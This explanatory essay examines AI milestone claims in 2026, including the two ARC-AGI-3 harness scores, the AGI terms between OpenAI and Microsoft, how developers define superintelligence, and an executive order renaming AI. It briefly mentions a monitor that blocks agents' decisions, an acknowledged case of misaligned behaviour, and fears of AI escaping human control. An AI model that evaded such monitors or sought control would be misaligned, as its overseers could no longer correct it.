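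Those numbers do not show whether AI alone has doubled the pace of progress. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.6. Thezvi reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had.

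### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference comes from what each harness let Astra retain. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write down.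 The Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that the model's developer designed, preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

Memory mattered more than additional reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard result at maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for Standard.

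ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between developers. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the tools its developer built for it, and ARC Prize will now report both results. In its launch table, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, but Sol's score came from the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced how widely the mismatched comparison spread, including into TNW's own coverage. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol on the Standard harness, so OpenAI could have reported a large improvement without mixing the two.

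OpenAI had a reasonable case for its preferred set-up. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of a long game. ChatGPT and Codex don't work that way. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on a public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI published this five weeks before the launch, so it didn't devise the argument to rescue Astra's result, though it had begun looking into the settings because an earlier model did badly. The experiment also shows why 7.8% is the wrong figure to compare with 99.9%.

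This announcement has the best evidence of the three, because an outside body wrote the test, published it before the result and did the measuring. The word "saturates" was OpenAI's, and it holds only for the Provider Adapter. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work). It said again that it was not claiming AGI for Astra, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

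OpenAI's launch post also repeated the finding that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. That finding led to restrictions on what customers could do with the model, but the puzzle score had no effect on customers.

### AGI as a milestone

AGI is unusual among milestones because, for several years, reaching it would have had financial consequences. Under OpenAI's charter, a system counts as AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than people at "most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, the two companies agreed that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it.

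In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by profit. OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems capable of generating the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition is easier to audit than the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, but it doesn't measure intelligence. Narrow but popular products could meet it, and a very intelligent system might not if rivals offered the same abilities at a lower price.

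OpenAI also stood to gain by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft stood to gain by delaying it. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration OpenAI made. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, which news outlets put at 20%, until the panel verified AGI. At that rate, on revenue of $20 billion a year, verification would have saved OpenAI $4 billion a year. The new terms also extended Microsoft's rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI.

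In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed much of what still depended on declaring AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, so declaring AGI would no longer end them. Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can also sell its products through other cloud companies, and it launched Astra on Amazon's service as well as Microsoft's. Even under the earlier terms, declaring AGI would have moved money and intellectual property between the two companies but would not have required any safeguards.

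OpenAI had also divided the route to AGI into levels. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company had shown employees five: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, agents that take actions, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. OpenAI placed itself on the first level and close to the second.

The levels are based on the assumption that these abilities arrive in order, but Astra does not fit that order well. OpenAI reported that the model had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. That is a contribution to discovery, the fourth level. Yet the company's agents, which belong on the third level, still needed human help with many tasks shorter than a working day. Giving a model a single level would hide this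 difference, whereas a safety framework can include a separate rating for each dangerous ability.

### The case for and against announcing them

The main argument for announcing milestones is that the public can't otherwise see what is happening inside the developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presented the company's figures as a warning, arguing that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI made its intern claim the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

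Such posts can contain facts that matter more than the headline. OpenAI disclosed that in the week after it restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the share of its chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. This matters to anyone designing a rule to slow AI development, because restricting one model may simply move the chips to another. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic revealed that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time and that its monitor blocked one in 47,000 of their decisions. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, so the monitor blocked over 21,000 that month.

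Milestones can also make a company easier to hold accountable. OpenAI has promised an automated researcher by March 2028, and outsiders can check then whether it succeeded, but only if the company defines success in advance. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and judged the result. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) suspected that the vocabulary was shifting too, and thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, had become OpenAI's "new AGI".

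Critics also point to timing. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* noted that OpenAI announced the intern a day after acknowledging another case of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also published the ARC-AGI-3 score on the day it began selling the model. The timing of the score is more telling, because a company launching a product has a strong reason to choose its most flattering number, while OpenAI had already promised the intern by September, which is enough to explain an announcement that month. Anthropic released its 26% figure during a public argument over whether to slow AI development, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* presented it in that context, though a figure that worries legislators could also impress investors.

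According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended heavy redactions in METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. The concern is plausible, but the redactions make it harder for anyone else to check METR's conclusions.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor figures such as the automation index. This would be better than having its own models make the ratings. OpenAI wants a law requiring developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The law would have to specify common definitions and test conditions to make these reports comparable. Otherwise, each company would keep reporting results from whichever harness suited its model.

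## What superintelligence means and how each developer defines it

Several developers that once named AGI as their goal now say they are working towards superintelligence. The idea is about sixty years old, and its technical meaning has stayed fairly stable. Under that meaning, a superintelligence must far outperform the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Some developers' definitions are close to this, others are much weaker, and some companies use the word without ever having defined it.

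### The technical sense

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. He also thought that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon.

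The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word "superintelligence" standard. In an essay published in 1998, he used it for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it more briefly as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this version in a collection of such definitions. Bostrom called the 2014 definition tentative. The 1998 wording is clearer about which humans he meant, because it refers to the "best human brains" and the later one only to human performance.

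Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, although a week-long laboratory experiment would still take a week. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on problems that divide into parts. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* gives Bostrom's condition that the whole must vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, even if it thinks no faster than they do.

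Each form would produce different evidence. Ten thousand copies of a competent model, working day and night, might write more software than any company without having an idea that a competent engineer couldn't have had. Their output would be good evidence of speed or collective power, but not of quality. Quality seems distinct from speed, even though a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation a machine can. That person might need longer than the age of the universe, and wouldn't necessarily understand the answer.

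*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. It defines five levels of performance. An Emerging system is at least equal to an unskilled human, a Competent one reaches the median of skilled adults, and the Expert and Exceptional levels start at the 90th and 99th percentiles. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only people who have the skill, so a model's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. The paper reserves "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for systems that are both Superhuman and general, and lists no examples.

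Two columns are a crude way to record breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this objection and proposed five levels of generality instead, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it. The call doesn't define superintelligence, but an introductory note does so indirectly, by stating that many leading AI companies aim to build something that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and makes clear that the comparison is with all humans. A court enforcing a ban would need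 a more detailed definition, though a signatory may not.

### What a definition has to settle

These definitions differ in whom they compare the machine with, how many domains they cover, how large a lead they require, and what test would show that a machine had met them.

Whether a system counts as superintelligent can depend on whom it is compared with. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that people differ so much in any kind of cognitive work that there is no single human level to exceed. A definition has to specify whether the comparison is with the average person, the best individual or an organised group, and what tools they may use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, uses the hardest of these comparisons. It requires an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts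 who spend ten years on a single problem, on virtually all tasks and in a tenth of the time or less. For 20,000 experts, this means beating 200,000 person-years of work within a year.

The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, people could in theory match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it for the answer. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline for help with weapons serves a similar purpose.

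A model's level also depends on what share of tasks counts as "virtually all". Suppose a benchmark has ten equally important kinds of task. A model beats every human at six of them, matches the median skilled adult at three, and does worse than an unskilled person at one. On the scale that Morris and colleagues use, the model is an artificial superintelligence if a level requires success on more than half of the tasks, only Competent if it requires nine out of ten, and below the lowest level if it requires all ten. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people also fail at some things, but they don't specify it.

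Definitions are most often vague about the margin. Good wrote "far surpass" and Bostrom "greatly exceeds", and neither gave a number. The Superhuman level requires no minimum margin, so a system slightly better than the best person at every task would qualify. Any sensible definition has to make an exception for tasks that people already do perfectly. In noughts and crosses, for example, even a careful child can always get at least a draw, so no system can beat them.

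For a test, Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the report's authors:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system and the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could simulate. V is the system's average reward on a task, between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so a task whose description is ten bits longer counts for 1/1,024 as much. Since V can't exceed 1, a chess program that already plays perfectly can raise its score only by learning other tasks. The formula therefore rewards breadth much more than an enormous lead in one domain. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every task, and Genewein and colleagues use it only as a guide.

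Practical tests are less developed than the theory. Morris and colleagues deliberately propose no benchmark, because choosing the tasks would have to involve many more people and disciplines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing benchmarks don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

It is much easier to show that a system is not superintelligent than to show that it is, since it only takes a few ordinary kinds of task that people can do and the system can't. For capability thresholds, the harder task is showing that a system lacks an ability.

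### Hard cases

A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but it fails every definition above because it can do almost nothing else. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0, "No AI", in their table, although they say that a definition should consider what a system can do and not how it does it. On that principle, the calculator belongs with AlphaFold because it outperforms all humans at its task. Most people would agree that a calculator isn't intelligent, but the reason has to do with how it works, or with the fact that it never has to learn or choose anything.

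A chess engine is a better candidate, because chess demands planning and people long treated it as a sign of intelligence. It is also a domain in which the margin has a precise meaning. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

With a rating gap of 700 points, the weaker player should score about 1.7 points in 100 games. The gap between the best engines and the best humans is probably at least that large, though the comparison is approximate because engines earn their ratings mostly against each other. Morris and colleagues place Deep Blue, which narrowly beat the world champion in 1997, at the Exceptional level and the modern engine Stockfish at the Superhuman level. Over twenty-five years, engines went from slightly better than the best humans to overwhelmingly better, but their abilities did not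 become broader, and Stockfish still can't explain its moves or play draughts.

A large company also has breadth. No individual could design an airliner, certify it, finance it and sell it in fifty countries, so an aircraft maker far exceeds any single person in a wide range of cognitive work. If the definition covers "any intellect" and the comparison is with individuals, some companies arguably qualify already. Bostrom excludes them by requiring a collective superintelligence to vastly outstrip every current cognitive system, including large companies. Genewein and colleagues make such an organisation the standard that ASI has to beat.

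Companies also have less breadth than their size suggests. A firm can hire a great novelist, but 10,000 employees together don't write a better novel than she does alone. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with the best that a large group could achieve by any means, including giving the task to its most talented member.

The hardest case is a model that settles open mathematical problems but fails at ordinary office work, because such models exist. The AI results that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. But *AISN 65 measuring automation and superintelligence* reported that in late 2025 the best AI agent could automate only 2.5% of the work projects in a test called the Remote Labor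 Index. Agents have improved a great deal since, but those that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 still fell short of its standard for an employee.

A model can be reliable at finding proofs and unreliable at office work, because a proof search needs only one correct attempt, while a single wrong step can spoil an office project. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 200, and software can check each attempt. In 1,000 independent attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one valid proof, and the 995 or so failures use up only computing power. Now suppose the same model does each step of an office project correctly 98% of the time, and the project has 50 steps that nobody checks. It finishes without an error only 36% of the time.

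How broad this model looks depends on how one divides up cognitive work. It may be ahead of nearly everyone in several university subjects, but it is ahead in few of the tasks people do in ordinary office work. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" doesn't specify which division to use, though his earlier mention of wisdom and social skills suggests that he didn't mean a list of academic fields. On that reading, the model isn't broad enough to count as superintelligent, however good it is at mathematics.

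### The developers' own words

OpenAI's use of the term "superintelligence" has become less definite over time. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, which used the word for future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. That sets a lower bar than Bostrom's definition, both in whom AI must outperform and in how many domains. In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman said that OpenAI was turning towards "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", but he didn't define that sense. His June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, said humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, again without defining it.

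In a call to limit superintelligence on 30 November 2026, OpenAI still described it as something in the future. The company wants to limit how smart superintelligence becomes "relative to people" and says that society must decide how far it should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI doesn't specify which people or by how much. This usage makes superintelligence a matter of degree, and a company that uses the word this way never has to say whether it has built one.

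Meta gathered its AI teams into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of June 2025. A month later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, which described AI that would help each user reach their goals, create things and be a better friend. An assistant could fit this description without being better than any particular person at anything. On the same day, Zuckerberg gave investors a much stricter definition, telling them that Meta understood superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

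Microsoft also uses "superintelligence" in two senses, and *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) contains both. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, writes that if AGI matches human performance at all tasks, superintelligence goes far beyond it. But he proposes to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that serve people, stay under control and "tend towards the domain specific". He presents this narrowness as a safety feature, since a system limited to one field should be easier to contain.

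His main example is medical. Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of the case puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% at best. Yet Suleyman expects "medical superintelligence" only in the next few years. He describes it as "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics", together with strong planning and prediction in the clinic. A system could meet that description by matching good doctors, in which case it would fall short of the technical sense of superintelligence in its margin over humans as well as its breadth.

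Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he objected that "AGI" was imprecise and had gathered hype and associations with science fiction. Both objections also apply to "superintelligence". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes powerful AI as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can, for example, prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It can also do anything a person could do through a computer.

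This is more specific than anything Altman or Zuckerberg has offered, and someone could check the examples one at a time. It sets a somewhat lower bar than superintelligence, because "most" fields is fewer than virtually all and Amodei doesn't say how much smarter the system has to be. Lockwood quotes an even looser phrase that Amodei used earlier, in January 2025, about AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", which would allow a good number of people to still be smarter than the AI.

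Google DeepMind has published the most careful definitions of superintelligence, although both come from research papers and may not be company policy. The 2023 definition requires a system to outperform every individual, and the 2026 definition raises the standard to outperforming an entire research field. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that systems could fall between these two standards, and accept that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too.

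Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition based on whether people can still contribute. A system would qualify if it did as well alone as it did with a large group of humans. Unlike a contest with 20,000 hypothetical experts, this could be tested, at least for one kind of task at a time, by comparing the system working alone with teams that use it. The researchers rejected the definition, partly because the threshold could become much higher if people with AI tools keep improving, and partly because people would still have to decide what was worth doing.

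Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues after leaving OpenAI. In its founding announcement of June 2024, the company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" but didn't define the term. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever described something like an exceptionally quick student, able to learn any job but not yet able to do them all. Such a system would not meet most definitions of superintelligence at release, but might meet them a few years later.

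xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and the definition comes from its founder, Elon Musk. Speaking to young entrepreneurs in June 2025, he defined digital superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything", and expected it by the end of 2026 at the latest. Few claims in this area are so easy to check. One ordinary task at which a person beats every model would refute it, and Epoch AI's results suggest that plenty remain.

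Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was now certain to arrive and was only a starting point. He said the final goal was ASI that improves itself and surpasses humans in every area. He described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then acts to assist them, then improves itself. Wu makes self-improvement part of the definition, whereas Good had argued that it would follow from surpassing humans. Under Wu's definition, a system that surpassed humans but couldn't improve itself wouldn't count as ASI.

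The last column of the table shows whether anyone could prove a developer wrong if it claimed to have built what it describes.

| Developer and date | Compared with whom | Domains | Margin | Test | Could a claim be shown false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Experts; a large corporation for output | Most | Exceeds experts; equals the corporation | None given | Yes |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | "People" | Not stated | A matter of degree | None for the word itself | No |
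| Meta, essay of July 2025 | Nobody | A user's own goals | None | None | No; names a product |
| Meta, to investors, July 2025 | Humans | Every one | Surpasses | None given | Yes, by one clear failure |
| Microsoft, general sense, November 2025 | Humans | All tasks | Far beyond | None given | Yes |
| Microsoft, medical, November 2025 | Medical experts | Diagnosis and clinical planning | None; equal is enough | Published case puzzles, for part of it | Yes; also names a product |
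| Anthropic, "powerful AI", January 2026 | A Nobel Prize winner | Most relevant fields | Smarter, by no stated amount | Examples, such as unsolved theorems | Largely |
| Google DeepMind, 2023 | Every skilled individual | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any lead | Left to a future benchmark | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Tens of thousands of experts | Virtually all | Better results, ten times sooner | A thought experiment | Yes, but almost impossible to confirm |
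| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None | No; an aspiration and a product |
| xAI (Musk), June 2025 | Any human | Everything | Smarter | None given | Yes, by one clear failure |
| Alibaba, September 2025 | Humans | Across the board | Surpasses | Self-improvement | Partly; mainly an aspiration |

The petition's introductory note is therefore accurate for some companies. Zuckerberg's remark to investors, Musk's definition and Wu's speech all describe a machine that beats people at everything. The note fits Anthropic and OpenAI less well, and Suleyman rejects the goal of a system "designed to beat all humans at all tasks".

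The definitions of superintelligence that would let someone disprove a claim to have built it are mostly the ones that set the highest bar, and developers have given little thought to how anyone would confirm that a system meets them. When a company has used the word for something it intends to sell, it has usually dropped the comparison with human ability or lowered the standard.

None of the capability thresholds in the developers' safety frameworks depends on the term "superintelligence". The closest is OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, which a research agent would reach even if it were superhuman in only that field. A model could cross every threshold OpenAI has written without being superintelligent in the technical sense, so a developer's duties under its safety framework don't change when it calls its model superintelligent or denies that it is.

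### Whether the word already applies in some fields

Some people think, with good reason, that current models have already reached superintelligence in certain fields, above all mathematics. The idea of superintelligence became important because of the prospect of machines that could do intellectual work beyond any human, and this seems to have happened in mathematics. A proof is also unusually good evidence because it doesn't depend on a grader's taste, and when specialists have failed to solve a problem for decades, a model's result can be compared with theirs. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, already claimed that AI systems could outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions. Genewein and colleagues, who set the highest bar of anyone for superintelligence, agree that current models are superhuman in many respects.

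On this view, requiring breadth is a prejudice in favour of human abilities, and a system that transforms mathematics, medicine and chip design should be called superintelligent even if it is bad at routine office work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialised skills that evolved for particular purposes, and that nobody should expect the best machines to have the same ones. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system acquires important new skills. This measure gives the argument only limited support, because a system that can't learn office work after years of effort by its developers isn't obviously adaptable.

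Those who reject the term say that "superintelligence" was meant to describe broad ability. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that can do all the work of designing its successor, including choosing the project and noticing when it has gone wrong. The fear of losing control, which Bostrom's book made famous, concerns a system that combines planning, persuasion and technical skill, leaving people no weakness to exploit. A system that proves theorems but can't manage a budget doesn't raise either prospect in the same way. OpenAI acknowledged in its document that its systems were "spikey" and had serious weaknesses. If beating everyone in one field were enough, Stockfish and arguably the pocket calculator would already count as superintelligence. The phrase "narrow superhuman AI" already describes such systems accurately.

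The evidence within each field is also weaker than it appears. Developers publish their models' successes, but outsiders seldom learn how many problems the models attempted. The successes also don't show that the best mathematicians would have failed with the same effort, because many open problems have had only a few people working on them. In Microsoft's medical study, the doctors had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and search engines they would normally consult on a difficult case. The gap between 85% and 20% is too large for this restriction to explain entirely, but nobody knows how much of it would remain if the doctors could look things up.

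Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, would abandon the whole vocabulary. Sinha was writing after President Trump had urged the United Nations to say "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, and recalled Marvin Minsky's description of intelligence as a "suitcase word" into which people pack reasoning, perception, planning and other unrelated processes. If intelligence has no single essence, it makes little sense to ask whether a machine has more of it. That is a fair warning about the word, but the four dimensions still apply, because one can ask whether a model beats a given group of people, at given tasks, by a given amount, without deciding what intelligence is.

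These definitions could be tested in mathematics. A panel could choose 100 open problems of varied difficulty, seal the list, and give it to a model and to teams of specialists, all with the same deadline and access to the same libraries and non-AI software. If the model solved 40 and the teams solved five, few people would deny that it was far beyond human level in mathematical research. If it solved eight and they solved six, its past successes would look more like the result of many attempts and careful selection.

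Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports only the claim that the model is superhuman at some kinds of mathematics. Calling it superintelligent adds no information about its mathematics and wrongly implies that it is also superhuman at everything else.

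## How the word superintelligence is stretched

A term is diluted when people widen it to cover things that don't meet its original definition. Calling a model superintelligent because it excels at mathematics is a mild case. Dilution is often harmless, as when people in Britain call any vacuum cleaner a hoover. It does harm when some people still need the narrow sense, for instance to write a law against what it describes or to judge what a company says it has built.

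### Four kinds of dilution

The word superintelligence can gradually shift from naming a goal to describing a product already on sale. In July 2025 it still named a goal. Duffy (2025), in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ isn’t here yet*, called it the theoretical point at which AI becomes smarter than all humans at all knowledge work, and Mark Zuckerberg told investors that it was probably years rather than quarters away (Axios, *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"*, 2025). By October 2026 Meta was selling shares as part of a plan to raise nearly $100 billion, and Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout* quoted Zuckerberg as saying, "Muse is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone." Muse is the name of Meta's current models and of the assistant that runs on them, and they don't surpass humans in every way. "How we bring" could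 describe the route to a distant goal, and Zuckerberg did call personal superintelligence a goal on Meta's earnings call that month, but an investor could easily take the sentence as a description of something Meta already sells.

Putting an adjective before "superintelligence" can weaken or remove the comparison with humans. Most adjectives narrow a noun without cancelling it, so a medical library is still a library. But as Microsoft uses "medical superintelligence", a system qualifies by matching experts in one field, so the adjective takes away something essential, as "toy" does in "toy car". "Personal superintelligence" loses even more of the meaning, since Meta's essay about it did not compare the product with humans at all.

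A team or brand name can imply a claim that nobody has made. Meta Superintelligence Labs is named after what it aims to build, while SpaceX uses the word for a business that already earns money. Its Super Intelligence segment rents out computing capacity and runs the chatbot Grok. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Eyes SpaceX-Tesla Merger, Huang Pitches ‘Financeable’ Chips* reported that the segment brought in $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the satellite internet service Starlink did. The segment's name makes it look as though customers paid that much for superintelligence, when some of them were renting chips.

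The word can also replace "AI" altogether, which is now official US government policy. Amar Ujala's *एआई की जगह ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’*, a Hindi news report from early November, found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had begun using "SI-powered" to describe surveillance technology in its tenders. The term presumably refers to the same software the agency would have called "AI-powered" in August.

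### A substitution test

A simple way to check whether "superintelligence" is being stretched in a sentence is to replace it with "AI". If the sentence still means the same thing, it made no claim about superintelligence.

| Statement | With "AI" instead | Loss of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Petition of October 2025: prohibit the development of superintelligence | Prohibit the development of AI | Almost total; the ban would now cover spam filters |
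| Musk, June 2025: digital superintelligence by the end of 2026 | AI by the end of 2026 | Total, since AI already exists |
| Zuckerberg, October 2026: Muse brings personal superintelligence to everyone | Muse brings personal AI to everyone | None that a user could check |
| SpaceX: revenue of the Super Intelligence segment | Revenue of the AI segment | None |
| A federal tender for "SI-powered" surveillance | "AI-powered" surveillance | None |

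The test identifies which claims have content, but not which are true. Musk's prediction has plenty of content, but the evidence is against it. A sentence can also be informative even when the word "superintelligence" adds nothing to it, as with the one giving SpaceX's revenue.

Zuckerberg's sentence is harder to classify because it is unclear what he meant by "superintelligence". If he meant it in the strict sense he gave investors in 2025, the sentence is false, and replacing the word with "AI" would remove much of its meaning. When a speaker's meaning is unclear, it helps to ask what evidence would make them withdraw the word. If no evidence would, they could have said "AI" without changing the meaning.

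### Executive Order 14434

MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that President Trump proposed the name "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations on 22 September 2026, saying that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". A week later, he signed the order telling agencies to use the new name in place of "AI". According to Amar Ujala, he had chosen it after a poll on X that also offered "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence".

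Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* printed the full text of the order. Federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms, but agencies don't have to change older regulations, contracts or grants.

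The order then defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That definition, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces, covers any machine-based system that can, for goals people have set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. Under the definition, such systems also perceive their surroundings, build models from what they perceive and use those models to work out options. A spam filter arguably does all of this, since it reads incoming mail, compares each message with patterns it has learned, predicts whether the message is junk and decides where to put it. It would therefore count as Super Intelligence under the order. Unlike the technical definition of superintelligence, the statutory one includes no comparison with humans.

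The order therefore changes almost nothing in law. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order amends no statute, places no duty on private companies and contains no penalty. Its practical effects are on language. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, has announced that it is updating its communications. Amar Ujala reported that researchers at the Pentagon and the national laboratories were still saying "AI" a month later and then correcting themselves.

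Another part of the order could matter more. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition of Super Intelligence. It is unclear whether he met the deadline, because the order lets him send the text to the president without publishing it. Only Congress can change the statute, but a change could have wide effects because many federal contracts and grant rules take their definition of AI from that law, as Mondaq, which publishes analysis by law firms, points out. A new definition could bring unchanged products under those rules or exempt them.

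Trump has since made stronger claims than the order does. On 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November, after the Fox News host Shannon Bream had used the old term, he wrote that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make the new one "mandatory", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. The SEC regulates what companies tell investors and has no authority over how television presenters speak.

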